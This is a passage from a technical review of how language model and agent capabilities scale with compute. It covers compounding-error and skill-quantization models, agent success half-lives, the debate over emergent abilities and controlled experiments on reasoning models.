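Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't independent. For instance, *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that in multiplication, models predict the last digit of the answer more accurately and more confidently after correct digits than after wrong ones, even though the last digit doesn't depend on the digits before it.

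For the same average accuracy per step, an AI completes more long tasks if its errors are concentrated in some problems than if they are spread evenly. Suppose an AI gets 90% of steps right on average because it is perfect on half the problems and has an 80% chance of getting each step right on the rest. It solves 66% of five-step problems, compared with 59% if it had a 90% chance of getting every step right on all problems. On 50-step problems, it solves 50% instead of 0.5%.

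Errors may also be concentrated in a few places. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that most errors occur at a small number of "key tokens", while grammar and context almost determine the rest. With a 1% error rate on every token, a text of 1,000 tokens would have a 0.004% chance of containing no errors. If only 50 of those tokens could go wrong, each at the same 1% rate, the chance would be about 60%. On this view, $L$ should be the number of important decisions in a task, which may grow much more slowly than the task's length in tokens.

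Fixing errors also lets an AI complete longer tasks. If it catches and fixes 90% of its errors, only a tenth are fatal and task length rises tenfold. More compute may also help it catch and fix errors. If the share of errors the AI misses falls as $C^{-b}$, the exponent for task length becomes $a + b$, which could exceed 1 even if neither $a$ nor $b$ does. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes some improvement of this kind. In a sample of failed attempts, a newer model adapted to its mistakes much more often than a 2023 version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked.

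Other evidence points the opposite way, towards error rates that rise as the context fills. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step fell as a task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, though reasoning before each answer removed that second effect. To see what this does to returns, let the error rate at step $i$ be proportional to $i^{\kappa-1}$. The total risk over $L$ steps is then roughly proportional to $L^{\kappa}$, and

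$$H \propto C^{a/\kappa}$$

A constant error rate gives $\kappa = 1$. If the rate rises in proportion to the step number, $\kappa = 2$ and the exponent is halved. If the rate falls during the task, $\kappa$ is below 1 and the exponent is larger. Returns are super-linear when $a$ is greater than $\kappa$.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that $p^L$ fits long repetitive tasks badly. They propose instead that small inaccuracies in attention build up over the text, and that the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. This would keep accuracy near 100% for short tasks before it falls as tasks get longer. In a simple case of their formula, with two independent directions in which errors can build up, an AI that succeeds half the time at a given length succeeds 94% of the time at half that length and 16% at twice that length. Under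 $p^L$, the figures would be 71% and 25%.

Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate and the number of error directions. In tests with about 200,000 prompts, it closely matched most results from three reasoning models on eight tasks, though it failed completely in one example. In their preferred version, task length grows as the inverse square root of the noise rate, so noise would have to fall faster than $C^{-2}$ for returns to be super-linear. But a version in which task length is inversely proportional to noise fits about as well, so the accuracy curves alone leave the returns exponent uncertain by a factor of two.

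### The half-life of an AI agent

The compounding model also applies to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools over many steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used it to interpret METR's data on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. Its 50% task length is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay:

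$$Q(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, and $T_{50}$, the agent's half-life, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The task lengths it can handle at 80%, 90% and 99% reliability are about 1/3, 1/7 and 1/70 of its half-life.

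Ord reasoned that longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them can cause the whole task to fail. His curve fit the data about as well overall as METR's, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that METR models success as a logistic S-curve in the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task.

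METR's figures already suggested a departure from a constant rate. Its 2025 paper found that task lengths at 80% reliability were 4 to 6 times shorter than at 50%, whereas a half-life implies about 3 times. Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change over time:

$$Q(t) = \exp\left(-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}\right)$$

The shape parameter $\kappa$ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Taken at face value, this means agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task. More capable models had lower failure rates throughout, but $\kappa$ showed no clear relationship with model size. Ord accepted the result in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate.

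The change matters most at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% task length of one hour, a constant failure rate implies 99% reliability on tasks of up to 52 seconds. With $\kappa = 0.6$, the limit is about 3 seconds. But Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fit about equally well, each doing better for seven models. Ord notes that the two curves' estimates of task length at 99% reliability differ by a factor of 20.

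Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, disputes that these curves show what happens during a task. Each of METR's tasks has a single length, so the curves compare different tasks. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier ones, and the failure rate seems to fall even if it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao simulated tasks whose failure rates were constant within each task but differed between tasks, and a Weibull fit gave $\kappa = 0.53$.

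The returns to compute depend on whether failure rates fall during each task or stay constant within tasks but differ between them. Suppose more compute scales all failure rates by $C^{-a}$. Task length then grows as $C^{1.67a}$ in the first case, with $\kappa = 0.6$, and as $C^{a}$ in the second. The two cases produce similar success curves, but with $a = 0.8$ only the first has super-linear returns.

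Repeated attempts at the same task help separate the two explanations. Suppose an agent succeeds on half its attempts at tasks of a certain length. Two attempts at the same task will both succeed 50% of the time if the agent always solves half the tasks and never the others, but only 25% of the time if every task is a coin flip. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no evidence of falling failure rates. In the older of two data releases, all five leading models appeared to have rising failure rates. The evidence was weaker in the newer release, where rates appeared to rise for three of five models in a comparable analysis and for none of ten in an analysis limited to tasks that people had actually been timed on.

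Even that method assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this by giving Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, chains of simple sums in which each result feeds into the next. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. In these tasks $p$ depends on $L$, so accuracy measured on short tasks overstates the length of task the model can complete.

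### Skills learned one at a time

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that predicting text requires many separate skills and facts, called "quanta", and that a network either has a given quantum or doesn't. The network learns the most useful quanta first. The paper also assumes that usefulness follows a power law, so that the quantum ranked $j$ is needed with a frequency proportional to $j^{-(\beta+1)}$, where $\beta$ is a positive constant.

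If lacking a skill adds the same loss each time the skill is needed, the removable loss after learning the first $n$ skills is the sum over all the skills still missing:

$$\sum_{j>n} j^{-(\beta+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\beta}}{\beta}$$

Many sudden jumps therefore add up to a smooth power law. Learning the next skill removes only about $\beta/n$ of the remaining loss, which is 0.04% when $n$ is 1,000 and $\beta$ is 0.4. That drop is too small to see on a chart of average loss, but the new skill can let the model answer questions that it failed without it.

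The model also implies how fast skills accumulate. If each takes up the same number of parameters, a network needs parameters in proportion to $n$. If it must see each skill a fixed number of times, it needs training examples in proportion to $n^{\beta+1}$, because the later skills are rarer. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times examples, so

$$n \propto C^{1/(\beta+2)}$$

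The exponent is always below one half. With $\beta = 0.4$, ten times the compute gives about 2.6 times as many skills. The quantization model can thus produce sudden abilities even though the total number of skills grows sub-linearly with compute.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data made of 500 parity problems. Each required computing the parity of a particular set of three bits, and some problems appeared far more often than others. As the networks or training sets grew, performance on each problem improved abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the required structure into the data.

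The evidence from real language is weaker. In the Pythia models, which range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary), some tokens became predictable suddenly at a certain size, but most improved gradually. Michaud and colleagues suggest this is because most tokens depend on several skills. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by how the smallest model appeared to predict them. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, while the theory predicted 1.08 from the loss curve. The measured exponent is uncertain by at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but is only a weak test of it.

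Skills may also depend on one another. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. In its alternative "domino" model, skills are learned one after another, and the number learned is proportional to training steps. Combined with the assumption about parameters, this would make the number of skills grow as the square root of compute, which is faster than in the quantization model but still sub-linear. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory to scarce text. Repeating text adds no new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text there is.

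### Where the two models disagree

Addition shows the difference between the models. Under compounding, accuracy on each digit rises smoothly, but accuracy on whole answers is a power of that accuracy and can seem to jump. Under quantization, carrying a 1 might be a separate skill. A network without that skill would do well on 23 + 45 and badly on 27 + 45, and its accuracy on digits that depend on carrying would jump once it learned the skill. Scoring each digit separately would remove the jump under compounding but not the one under quantization.

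Only the compounding model predicts how the threshold changes with task length. Twenty-digit sums should need $2^{1/a}$ times as much compute as ten-digit sums to reach 50% accuracy. The compounding model also implies that small language models occasionally succeed on long tasks, at a rate that a large enough test could measure. Schaeffer and colleagues ran larger tests on the GPT-3 family and found above-chance accuracy on both arithmetic tasks, even in the smallest model.

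Only the quantization model ties the timing of a jump to how common the skill is in the training data. A model should need about twice as many training examples in total to learn a skill that is half as common, and adding examples of that skill should make the jump happen earlier. Forecasts from the quantization model would therefore rely on how often a skill is useful in the training text, whereas forecasts from the compounding model rely on per-step accuracy measured in smaller models.

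The two can operate together, since a long task may need both a new skill and reliable execution. That makes the quantization model hard to refute, because any gradual improvement can be attributed to many small skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites later work that found breakthroughs in particular groups of examples while the average loss fell smoothly. It also cites work in which models learned component tasks before the tasks that combined them. Both findings fit the idea of discrete skills, though the second suggests that frequency alone doesn't determine the order in which skills are learned. Michaud and colleagues had one training run at each model size, so some of the abrupt changes they saw on single tokens could be noise. Training several networks of each size from different random starting points would show which jumps recur.

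## Comparisons of models of different scale, from arithmetic to broad benchmarks

The jumps that these mathematical models are meant to explain first drew attention when researchers compared language models of different sizes. The best-known jump was in performance on short sums.

### GPT-3 and short sums

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3, compares eight versions of the model. Each version answered 2,000 random arithmetic problems of each type, with 50 solved examples in the prompt, and got credit only if the whole answer was right. OpenAI trained every version on the same amount of text, so training compute rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

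| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% |

Going from 6.7 billion to 13 billion parameters roughly doubled the compute and raised accuracy more than fourfold on two-digit sums and ninefold on three-digit sums. The returns exponents for that step are 2.3 and 3.4, both strongly super-linear. For the last step, a 13-fold increase in compute, they drop to 0.2 and 0.9, partly because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

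The smaller versions did better than guessing. The most common sum of two random numbers below 100 is 99, and a model that always gave that answer would be right 1% of the time. The 2.7-billion-parameter version was right nine times as often. For three-digit sums, the best fixed guess is right 0.1% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter version was right 0.9% of the time, or on 18 problems out of 2,000, a gain too small to see on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%.

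Memorisation doesn't explain the results either. OpenAI searched the training text for the three-digit addition problems and found only 17 of the 2,000. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests the model was attempting the calculation. Its accuracy also fell as the numbers got longer, to about 25% on four-digit sums and 10% on five-digit ones.

The prompt mattered about as much as the size of the model. On two-digit sums, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 15.4% with no solved examples in the prompt, 73.0% with one and 55.5% with fifty. Adding a single example raised its score by more than the doubling in size did. Part of the apparent improvement in arithmetic may come from larger models being better at interpreting the prompt.

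*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) gives that idea some support. It reports that the loss on correct arithmetic answers improved smoothly with model size, but that behaviour went through recognisable phases. When asked for the first and second presidents of the United States, the smallest models assigned almost no probability to the correct answers. Larger models favoured George Washington for both questions, and only the largest got both right.

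Simple addition no longer separates current models. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters and no special training in arithmetic, and they scored between 98.5% and 100%. Three of the four have fewer parameters than the GPT-3 version that scored 55.5%. However, developers now train small models on far more text than GPT-3 had, so a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. The remaining question about addition is how many numbers a model can handle, which experiments with adjustable problem sizes can measure better than a fixed test.

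### The list of emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases like GPT-3's arithmetic in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The table lists some of their examples, with the training compute of the smallest model that showed each ability.

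| Ability | Training compute (operations) | Model and parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Benefiting from written steps in eight-digit addition, after special training | $8.9 \times 10^{19}$ | LaMDA, 40 million |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ | GPT-3, 13 billion |
| Benefiting from a chain of thought on mathematical word problems | $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ | LaMDA, 68 billion |
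| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ | GPT-3, 175 billion |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ | GPT-3, 175 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ | PaLM, 540 billion |

These thresholds depend on the method as well as the task. Writing out the steps began to help models with eight-digit sums at about 1/3,500 of the compute that GPT-3 needed for four- and five-digit sums without them, but only if the models had been trained on such steps. The thresholds also vary between model families. On a mixed test of short arithmetic, GPT-3 improved sharply at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations and Google's LaMDA at about $10^{23}$. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower the thresholds further.

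The last row of the table shows that a flat curve can still rise at a larger scale. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on the word-meaning test with one example in the prompt, and OpenAI suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without a major change of design. But on dozens of tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers, even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance.

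### Which of Gopher's 152 tasks gained from scale

Lists of emergent abilities include only tasks where performance jumped, so we can learn little from them about how tasks in general respond to compute. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) tested a broader range of tasks in *Scaling Language Models*. They trained six models at DeepMind, with 44 million to 280 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens. They compared the largest, Gopher, with the best of the smaller ones on 152 tasks. The second largest had 7.1 billion parameters, so Gopher took about 39 times as much training compute.

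Gopher outperformed the smaller models by more than 25% in relative terms on 79 tasks and by up to 25% on 57. It did the same or worse on the other 16. A 25% gain from 39 times the compute is a returns exponent of only 0.06. Among the BIG-Bench tasks, the largest gain was in detecting figures of speech, where accuracy rose from 16.8% to 52.7%, an exponent of 0.31. Super-linear returns would require a score to rise more than 39-fold, which was impossible on most of these tests. Guessing already earns 25% on a question with four options, so the score can rise at most fourfold.

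Performance improved most in medicine, science and technology, the social sciences and the humanities, and much less in mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense. The smaller models were already fairly good at common sense. Gopher scored lower than smaller models on some mathematical tasks, including abstract algebra and high-school mathematics.

Knowledge seems to account for much of the difference. In a fact-checking test without supporting documents, larger models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but not at telling false claims from those with too little evidence to judge. Rae and colleagues took this to mean that the larger models knew more facts, not that they understood misinformation more deeply. They also thought scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs on some kinds of mathematical and logical problems.

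Developers have since made those breakthroughs by changing more than scale. Gopher had to pick the most probable option without writing out any working. Wei and colleagues describe experiments in which writing out a chain of thought helped only models trained with about $10^{23}$ operations or more. Reasoning models then made long chains of thought routine. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes these models' ability to carry out multi-step tasks to large-scale reinforcement learning and inference-time search.

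The ranking of subjects can reverse when the extra compute goes to inference instead of model size. In AISI's token-budget tests, described at the start, extra inference compute helped far more on expert mathematics than on clinical reasoning, whereas a larger model had helped more in medicine than in mathematics. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the small gains in mathematics came from larger models that answered without working through the problems, and would have been a poor forecast of how much mathematics gains from compute in general.

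### The argument that scoring creates the jumps

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that emergent abilities come mainly from the way researchers score answers. If a test requires every digit to be right, smooth progress on single digits can look like a jump (the compounding model). The jump looks sharper when the test has so few questions that a low success rate shows up as zero, or when there are too few models in the range where scores climb.

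Their main evidence on arithmetic came from rescoring the same GPT-3 answers. They replaced accuracy with token edit distance, which counts the token changes needed to correct an answer, so an answer with one wrong digit out of five loses only part of the credit. Progress on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition then looked smooth. But only four GPT-3 models were available to them, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so the results can't rule out a sharp bend between those sizes.

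"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines which metrics the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench appear under. In a hand-labelled list of these abilities, only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any, and 2 of those accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Those two were exact string match and multiple-choice grade, which gives a point only if the model puts the most probability on the right option. This suggests that the choice of metric may create the jumps, but the 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those two metrics. If nearly all of them do, nearly all jumps will appear there whatever causes them.

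In a third test, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose. They trained small image networks, which weren't known for emergent abilities, and scored them with a discontinuous metric. One network that reconstructed photographs then seemed to gain this ability suddenly as its size increased. This shows that such a metric can produce a jump, but doesn't prove that it produced the ones in language models.

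Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this argument. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were flat, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues. But they couldn't predict from the loss at what size the scores would start to rise, and they pointed out that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where answers are too short for errors to compound.

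A user who needs the exact total of an invoice gets no benefit from a total with one wrong digit, even if a metric gives it partial credit. On these grounds, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) object in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* that a smoother metric doesn't explain a sudden rise in the metric people care about. The two sides are partly answering different questions. A smooth score may reveal progress that lets researchers predict a jump, but the jump in usefulness is still real for people who rely on exact answers.

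### A threshold in pre-training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the most direct reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against pre-training loss rather than size or compute. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time did about as well as a larger one with the same loss.

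On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores were no better than guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Those four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the school mathematics test GSM8K. Du and colleagues think these four behaved differently because they are harder.

Their result turns a smooth scaling law into a threshold. Suppose the amount of training text is fixed and loss falls with the number of parameters $N$ as

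$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no model can remove, and $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants. If a benchmark stays at chance until loss falls below $\eta$, then only models with

$$N \ge N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

will show any ability on it. Nothing in the loss curve itself marks the spot.

To answer the objection about scoring, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The first, the probability that the model gave to the right option, also stayed flat until loss reached the threshold. The second was the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that LaMDA's emergent abilities disappeared under this measure.

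The Brier score did improve before loss fell to the threshold, but Du and colleagues explain that this need not mean progress on the task. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence on a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Lower scores are better, so the second model appears twice as good, although neither does better than chance at picking the answer. The models in the study did no better than 0.75 until loss reached the threshold. A smooth Brier curve may therefore show a model becoming less overconfident before it gets any better at the task.

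This is strong evidence that all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain every case. But it covers only the two multiple-choice exams, because Du and colleagues didn't rescore the mathematics tests this way. Their curves also bend and then climb gradually, so "jump" is too strong a word. The value 2.2 applies only to their models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides text into tokens.

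A wide gap between model sizes can also make a smooth curve look like a jump. On the high-school questions in RACE, a reading test for school pupils, the Gopher family's 7.1-billion-parameter model scored 30.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the much larger Gopher scored 71.6%. Du and colleagues, who plotted many more points, found that RACE scores improved smoothly from the beginning.

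### Curves that accelerate

Hu and colleagues developed PassUntil to measure progress in models that almost always fail. It samples answers to a question until one passes, up to about 100,000 times. If the first correct answer comes on attempt 20,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 20,000, where an ordinary test would record zero. The method doesn't work for multiple-choice questions because random guesses often pass.

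Researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict the performance of the largest. Their best prediction was a success rate of 5.987% on the programming problems in HumanEval, where the actual rate was 5.990%. The paper highlights this match, but in the second series the same method was off by 3% on HumanEval, 2% on a test about dates and 19% on a test of naming films from emojis. Those are still good predictions for success rates as low as 0.3%, which most tests could barely detect.

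This kind of prediction failed on some tasks. If the success rate $Q$ follows a steady scaling law, $\log(-\log Q)$ plotted against the logarithm of model size is a straight line. On five of eight tasks that required models to follow unusual patterns in the prompt, the line bent downwards, so performance improved faster with size among the larger models than among the smaller ones. Results on the other three were unclear because the tasks were too hard for the smallest models.

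Hu and colleagues then proved that requiring several steps can't by itself produce this acceleration. If each step has its own scaling law, easy steps improve quickly at first, but the slowest-improving step eventually limits the whole task and overall progress slows. They suggest instead that a model may contain several internal mechanisms for the same task. A mechanism that improves faster with model size can start out worse and later take over, making overall progress accelerate. A formula with two such mechanisms fitted the data better, but it has more adjustable numbers, and each task had only 20 questions. Hu and colleagues describe their test of the idea as superficial.

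The published GPT-3 figures show the same kind of bend. For three-digit sums, $-\ln Q$ fell with an exponent of about 0.08 between the 125-million and 6.7-billion-parameter versions. The exponent was about 0.95 both from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters and from 13 to 175 billion. It would have been constant under the compounding model with a steady power law. Subtracting lucky guesses barely changes these numbers. Exact scoring made the jump in arithmetic look larger, but errors on the digits also seem to have begun falling much faster somewhere above 6.7 billion parameters.

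*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) groups the questions in a benchmark by difficulty. As models grow, performance on easy questions first rises, then dips, then improves steadily. Performance on hard questions first falls and later recovers. While the two groups move in opposite directions, the average score can stay flat even though performance on each group is changing considerably.

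The paper links the dip on easy questions to "deep double descent", a known pattern in which neural networks get worse over some range of sizes before improving again. For the hard questions, it suggests that small models learn misleading shortcuts. One question is where heat doesn't flow from, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models ignore the "doesn't" and confidently choose a wrong option. A tiny model guessing at random would do better, as would a large one that takes the whole question into account.

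### Luck in training

Nearly all these comparisons use one training run at each size because training is expensive. Training starts from random parameter values, and two runs that differ only in those values can end up with different abilities. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that on some tasks runs fall into two clusters, one that succeeds and one that fails. As models get larger, the share of successful runs rises smoothly. The same sequence of sizes can show gradual improvement or a sudden jump, depending on the random starting values.

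For example, suppose four models of increasing size have a 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% chance of learning a skill. If a developer trains one model of each size, there is a 71% chance that the results will show a clean jump, where every model up to some size fails and every larger one succeeds. A second developer might see the jump at a different size. An average over many runs would show a steady rise.

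*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tracks when skills appear during training in five sizes of the Pythia language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points for each. Skills appeared abruptly, when a model learned the attention pattern (which earlier tokens to look at) that a task relies on. This fits the quantization model's idea that networks acquire some skills all at once, but here the timing was unpredictable and depended heavily on chance.

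These results undermine the idea that an ability appears at a fixed model size. They also don't favour the view that scoring explains everything, because Zhao and colleagues found the same two clusters with continuous measures of loss. It is unclear how much luck matters for frontier models, which are thousands of times larger than the Pythia models and which nobody trains ten times.

By late 2026 the dispute had narrowed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps. It cites sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations during single training runs. According to the review, researchers still don't know which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in internal mechanism.

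### How well compute predicts benchmark scores

Average scores are much easier to predict than scores on single tasks. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) extrapolated BIG-Bench results to models with ten times the training compute. The predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for an average over many hard tasks, and typically by about 18 points for individual tasks. Jumps on different tasks come at different scales, so they largely even out in an average. The quantization model gets a smooth loss curve from many sudden steps in the same way.

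An error of 6 points is small enough for a rough forecast of general progress, but an error of 18 points could be the difference between a tool that mostly fails and one worth using. Forecasts of self-improvement depend on particular abilities, such as designing experiments or finding bugs, and a good fit to a broad index doesn't make those abilities predictable. Krajewski and colleagues predicted single benchmarks more accurately, with the average error of 2 points reported earlier, but they controlled the training themselves and extrapolated over a smaller range.

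Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed about 100 existing public models. They found that a few underlying abilities account for most of the differences in benchmark scores. Model families differ in how efficiently they turn training compute into these abilities, but the abilities predict performance on harder tasks in much the same way across families. On several supposedly emergent tasks, performance rose with these abilities along smooth S-curves, which the researchers could predict from weaker models.

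This makes forecasting cheaper because nobody has to train a new series of models. But to predict a score from a compute budget, a forecaster must still know how efficiently the next model family will use compute, which depends on data and methods that may not exist yet.

Forecasting when a model will reach a given score is even harder, because it also depends on when someone decides to use the compute needed. In September 2021, a group of 73 forecasters expected the best MMLU score to reach 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Rae and colleagues reported in 2021 that Gopher scored 60.0%, already above the forecast for June 2022.

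### Size, data and training change together

The RACE results also show that comparisons between model families can mislead. On the high-school questions, GPT-3 scored 46.8% with 175 billion parameters, Gopher scored 71.6% with 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, scored 47.9% with 530 billion. Differences in training text and methods are a more likely explanation for this rise and fall than size. A group of much smaller models, with 223 million parameters each, scored 90.5% after being fine-tuned on this kind of question.

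Parameter count is a poor proxy for compute. DeepMind's Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as Gopher but used about the same training compute, because it was trained on more text. As Du and colleagues point out, Meta's LLaMA-13B beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, thanks to more training tokens and better data filtering. Attributing that improvement to compute would give a returns exponent with the wrong sign.

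Comparisons within one model family avoid some of these problems, since the GPT-3 and Gopher teams kept the training text fixed, but the exponents then describe one particular training recipe. Both teams gave their largest models no more text than their smallest, and later work on Chinchilla showed that large models needed more. The same compute could probably have produced larger gains than those measured if model size and text had been better balanced.

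Test questions that leak into the training data are another source of error. Rae and colleagues removed training documents that closely resembled the older tests, but warned that some leakage could remain. A larger model may memorize more of the leaked questions, and the higher score would look like a return to scale.

Newer models are harder to compare because developers also vary the amount of reinforcement learning and the length of the chain of thought. When a reasoning model beats its predecessor at mathematics, the improvement may come from a larger base model, better data, more reinforcement learning or more tokens per answer. Public benchmark scores alone can't show how much each factor contributed, which requires experiments that change one factor at a time.

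## Controlled experiments on problems whose size can be set

Some problems can be set to any size, so a researcher can make them longer without changing anything else. The researcher can then measure performance by the largest instance a model can solve, one of the few measures suited to estimating a returns exponent. A computer can also generate and mark as many new problems as needed, which removes the concern that test questions have leaked into the training data.

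### Four simple tasks at twelve sizes

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five reasoning models with 1.5, 7, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek made them by distillation, which means it trained smaller existing models on the output of its 671-billion-parameter model R1.

The four tasks were adding a list of whole numbers between 0 and 100, deciding whether a string of brackets was properly nested, finding the parity of a string of bits, and reporting the item at a given position in a list. All four have fast polynomial-time algorithms. Problems ranged from 2 to 500 items, with 100 random instances at each of twelve sizes. Models could write up to 75,000 tokens, and an unfinished chain of thought counted as a wrong answer.

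For each model, Laber and colleagues fitted the share of correct answers at size $n$ with

$$p(n) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)\,e^{-n/\nu}$$

Here $p_0$ is the success rate at the small end, $p_\infty$ is the floor it approaches on very long problems, and $\nu$ is the decay scale. Each time the problem grows by $\nu$ items, the gap between the success rate and the floor shrinks to 37% of its previous size. If $p_0$ is 100% and $p_\infty$ is zero, this is the compounding model again, and $1/\nu$ is roughly the chance of an error on each item. Success then falls to 50% at $0.69\,\nu$ items, which gives the last column of this table for addition.

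| Parameters | Decay scale (numbers in the list) | List length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 26 | 18 |
| 7 billion | 67 | 46 |
| 14 billion | 131 | 91 |
| 32 billion | 212 | 147 |
| 70 billion | 364 | 252 |

The decay scale grows as the 0.69 power of the number of parameters (95% interval 0.53 to 0.85), so doubling the parameters makes the list about 1.6 times as long. These returns are clearly sub-linear, and they barely changed when the researchers varied how randomly the models chose tokens.

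The central estimates for the other three tasks are also below 1, but they are much less certain. The exponent for looking up an item is 0.52, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.86. On this task, the 14-billion-parameter model handled lists about twice as long as the 32-billion-parameter model.

For parity and brackets, the exponent depends on how the fitted curve treats the floor, the score that a model falls towards on long inputs. The larger models fell towards 50%, the score for guessing, while the smaller ones fell towards zero because they often gave no answer. A curve with one floor for all models gives an exponent of 0.69 for both tasks, with an interval that reaches 1.06 for brackets. A curve with a separate floor for each model predicts held-out results far better, and gives exponents of 0.25 for parity and 0.07 for brackets, with both intervals including zero. With separate floors,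 the decay scale for brackets is 27 for the smallest model and 34 for the largest. So the larger models mostly improved at giving an answer, and there is little sign that they could judge longer strings.

Larger models didn't solve the problems in fewer tokens either. For sums of about 120 numbers, the fitted length of a correct answer was roughly 3,400 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model, 11,700 for the 14-billion one, 4,500 for the 32-billion one and 9,000 for the largest. Laber and colleagues suggest that this is because an algorithm needs a certain number of steps whichever model runs it, and because developers usually reward models for correctness, not brevity.

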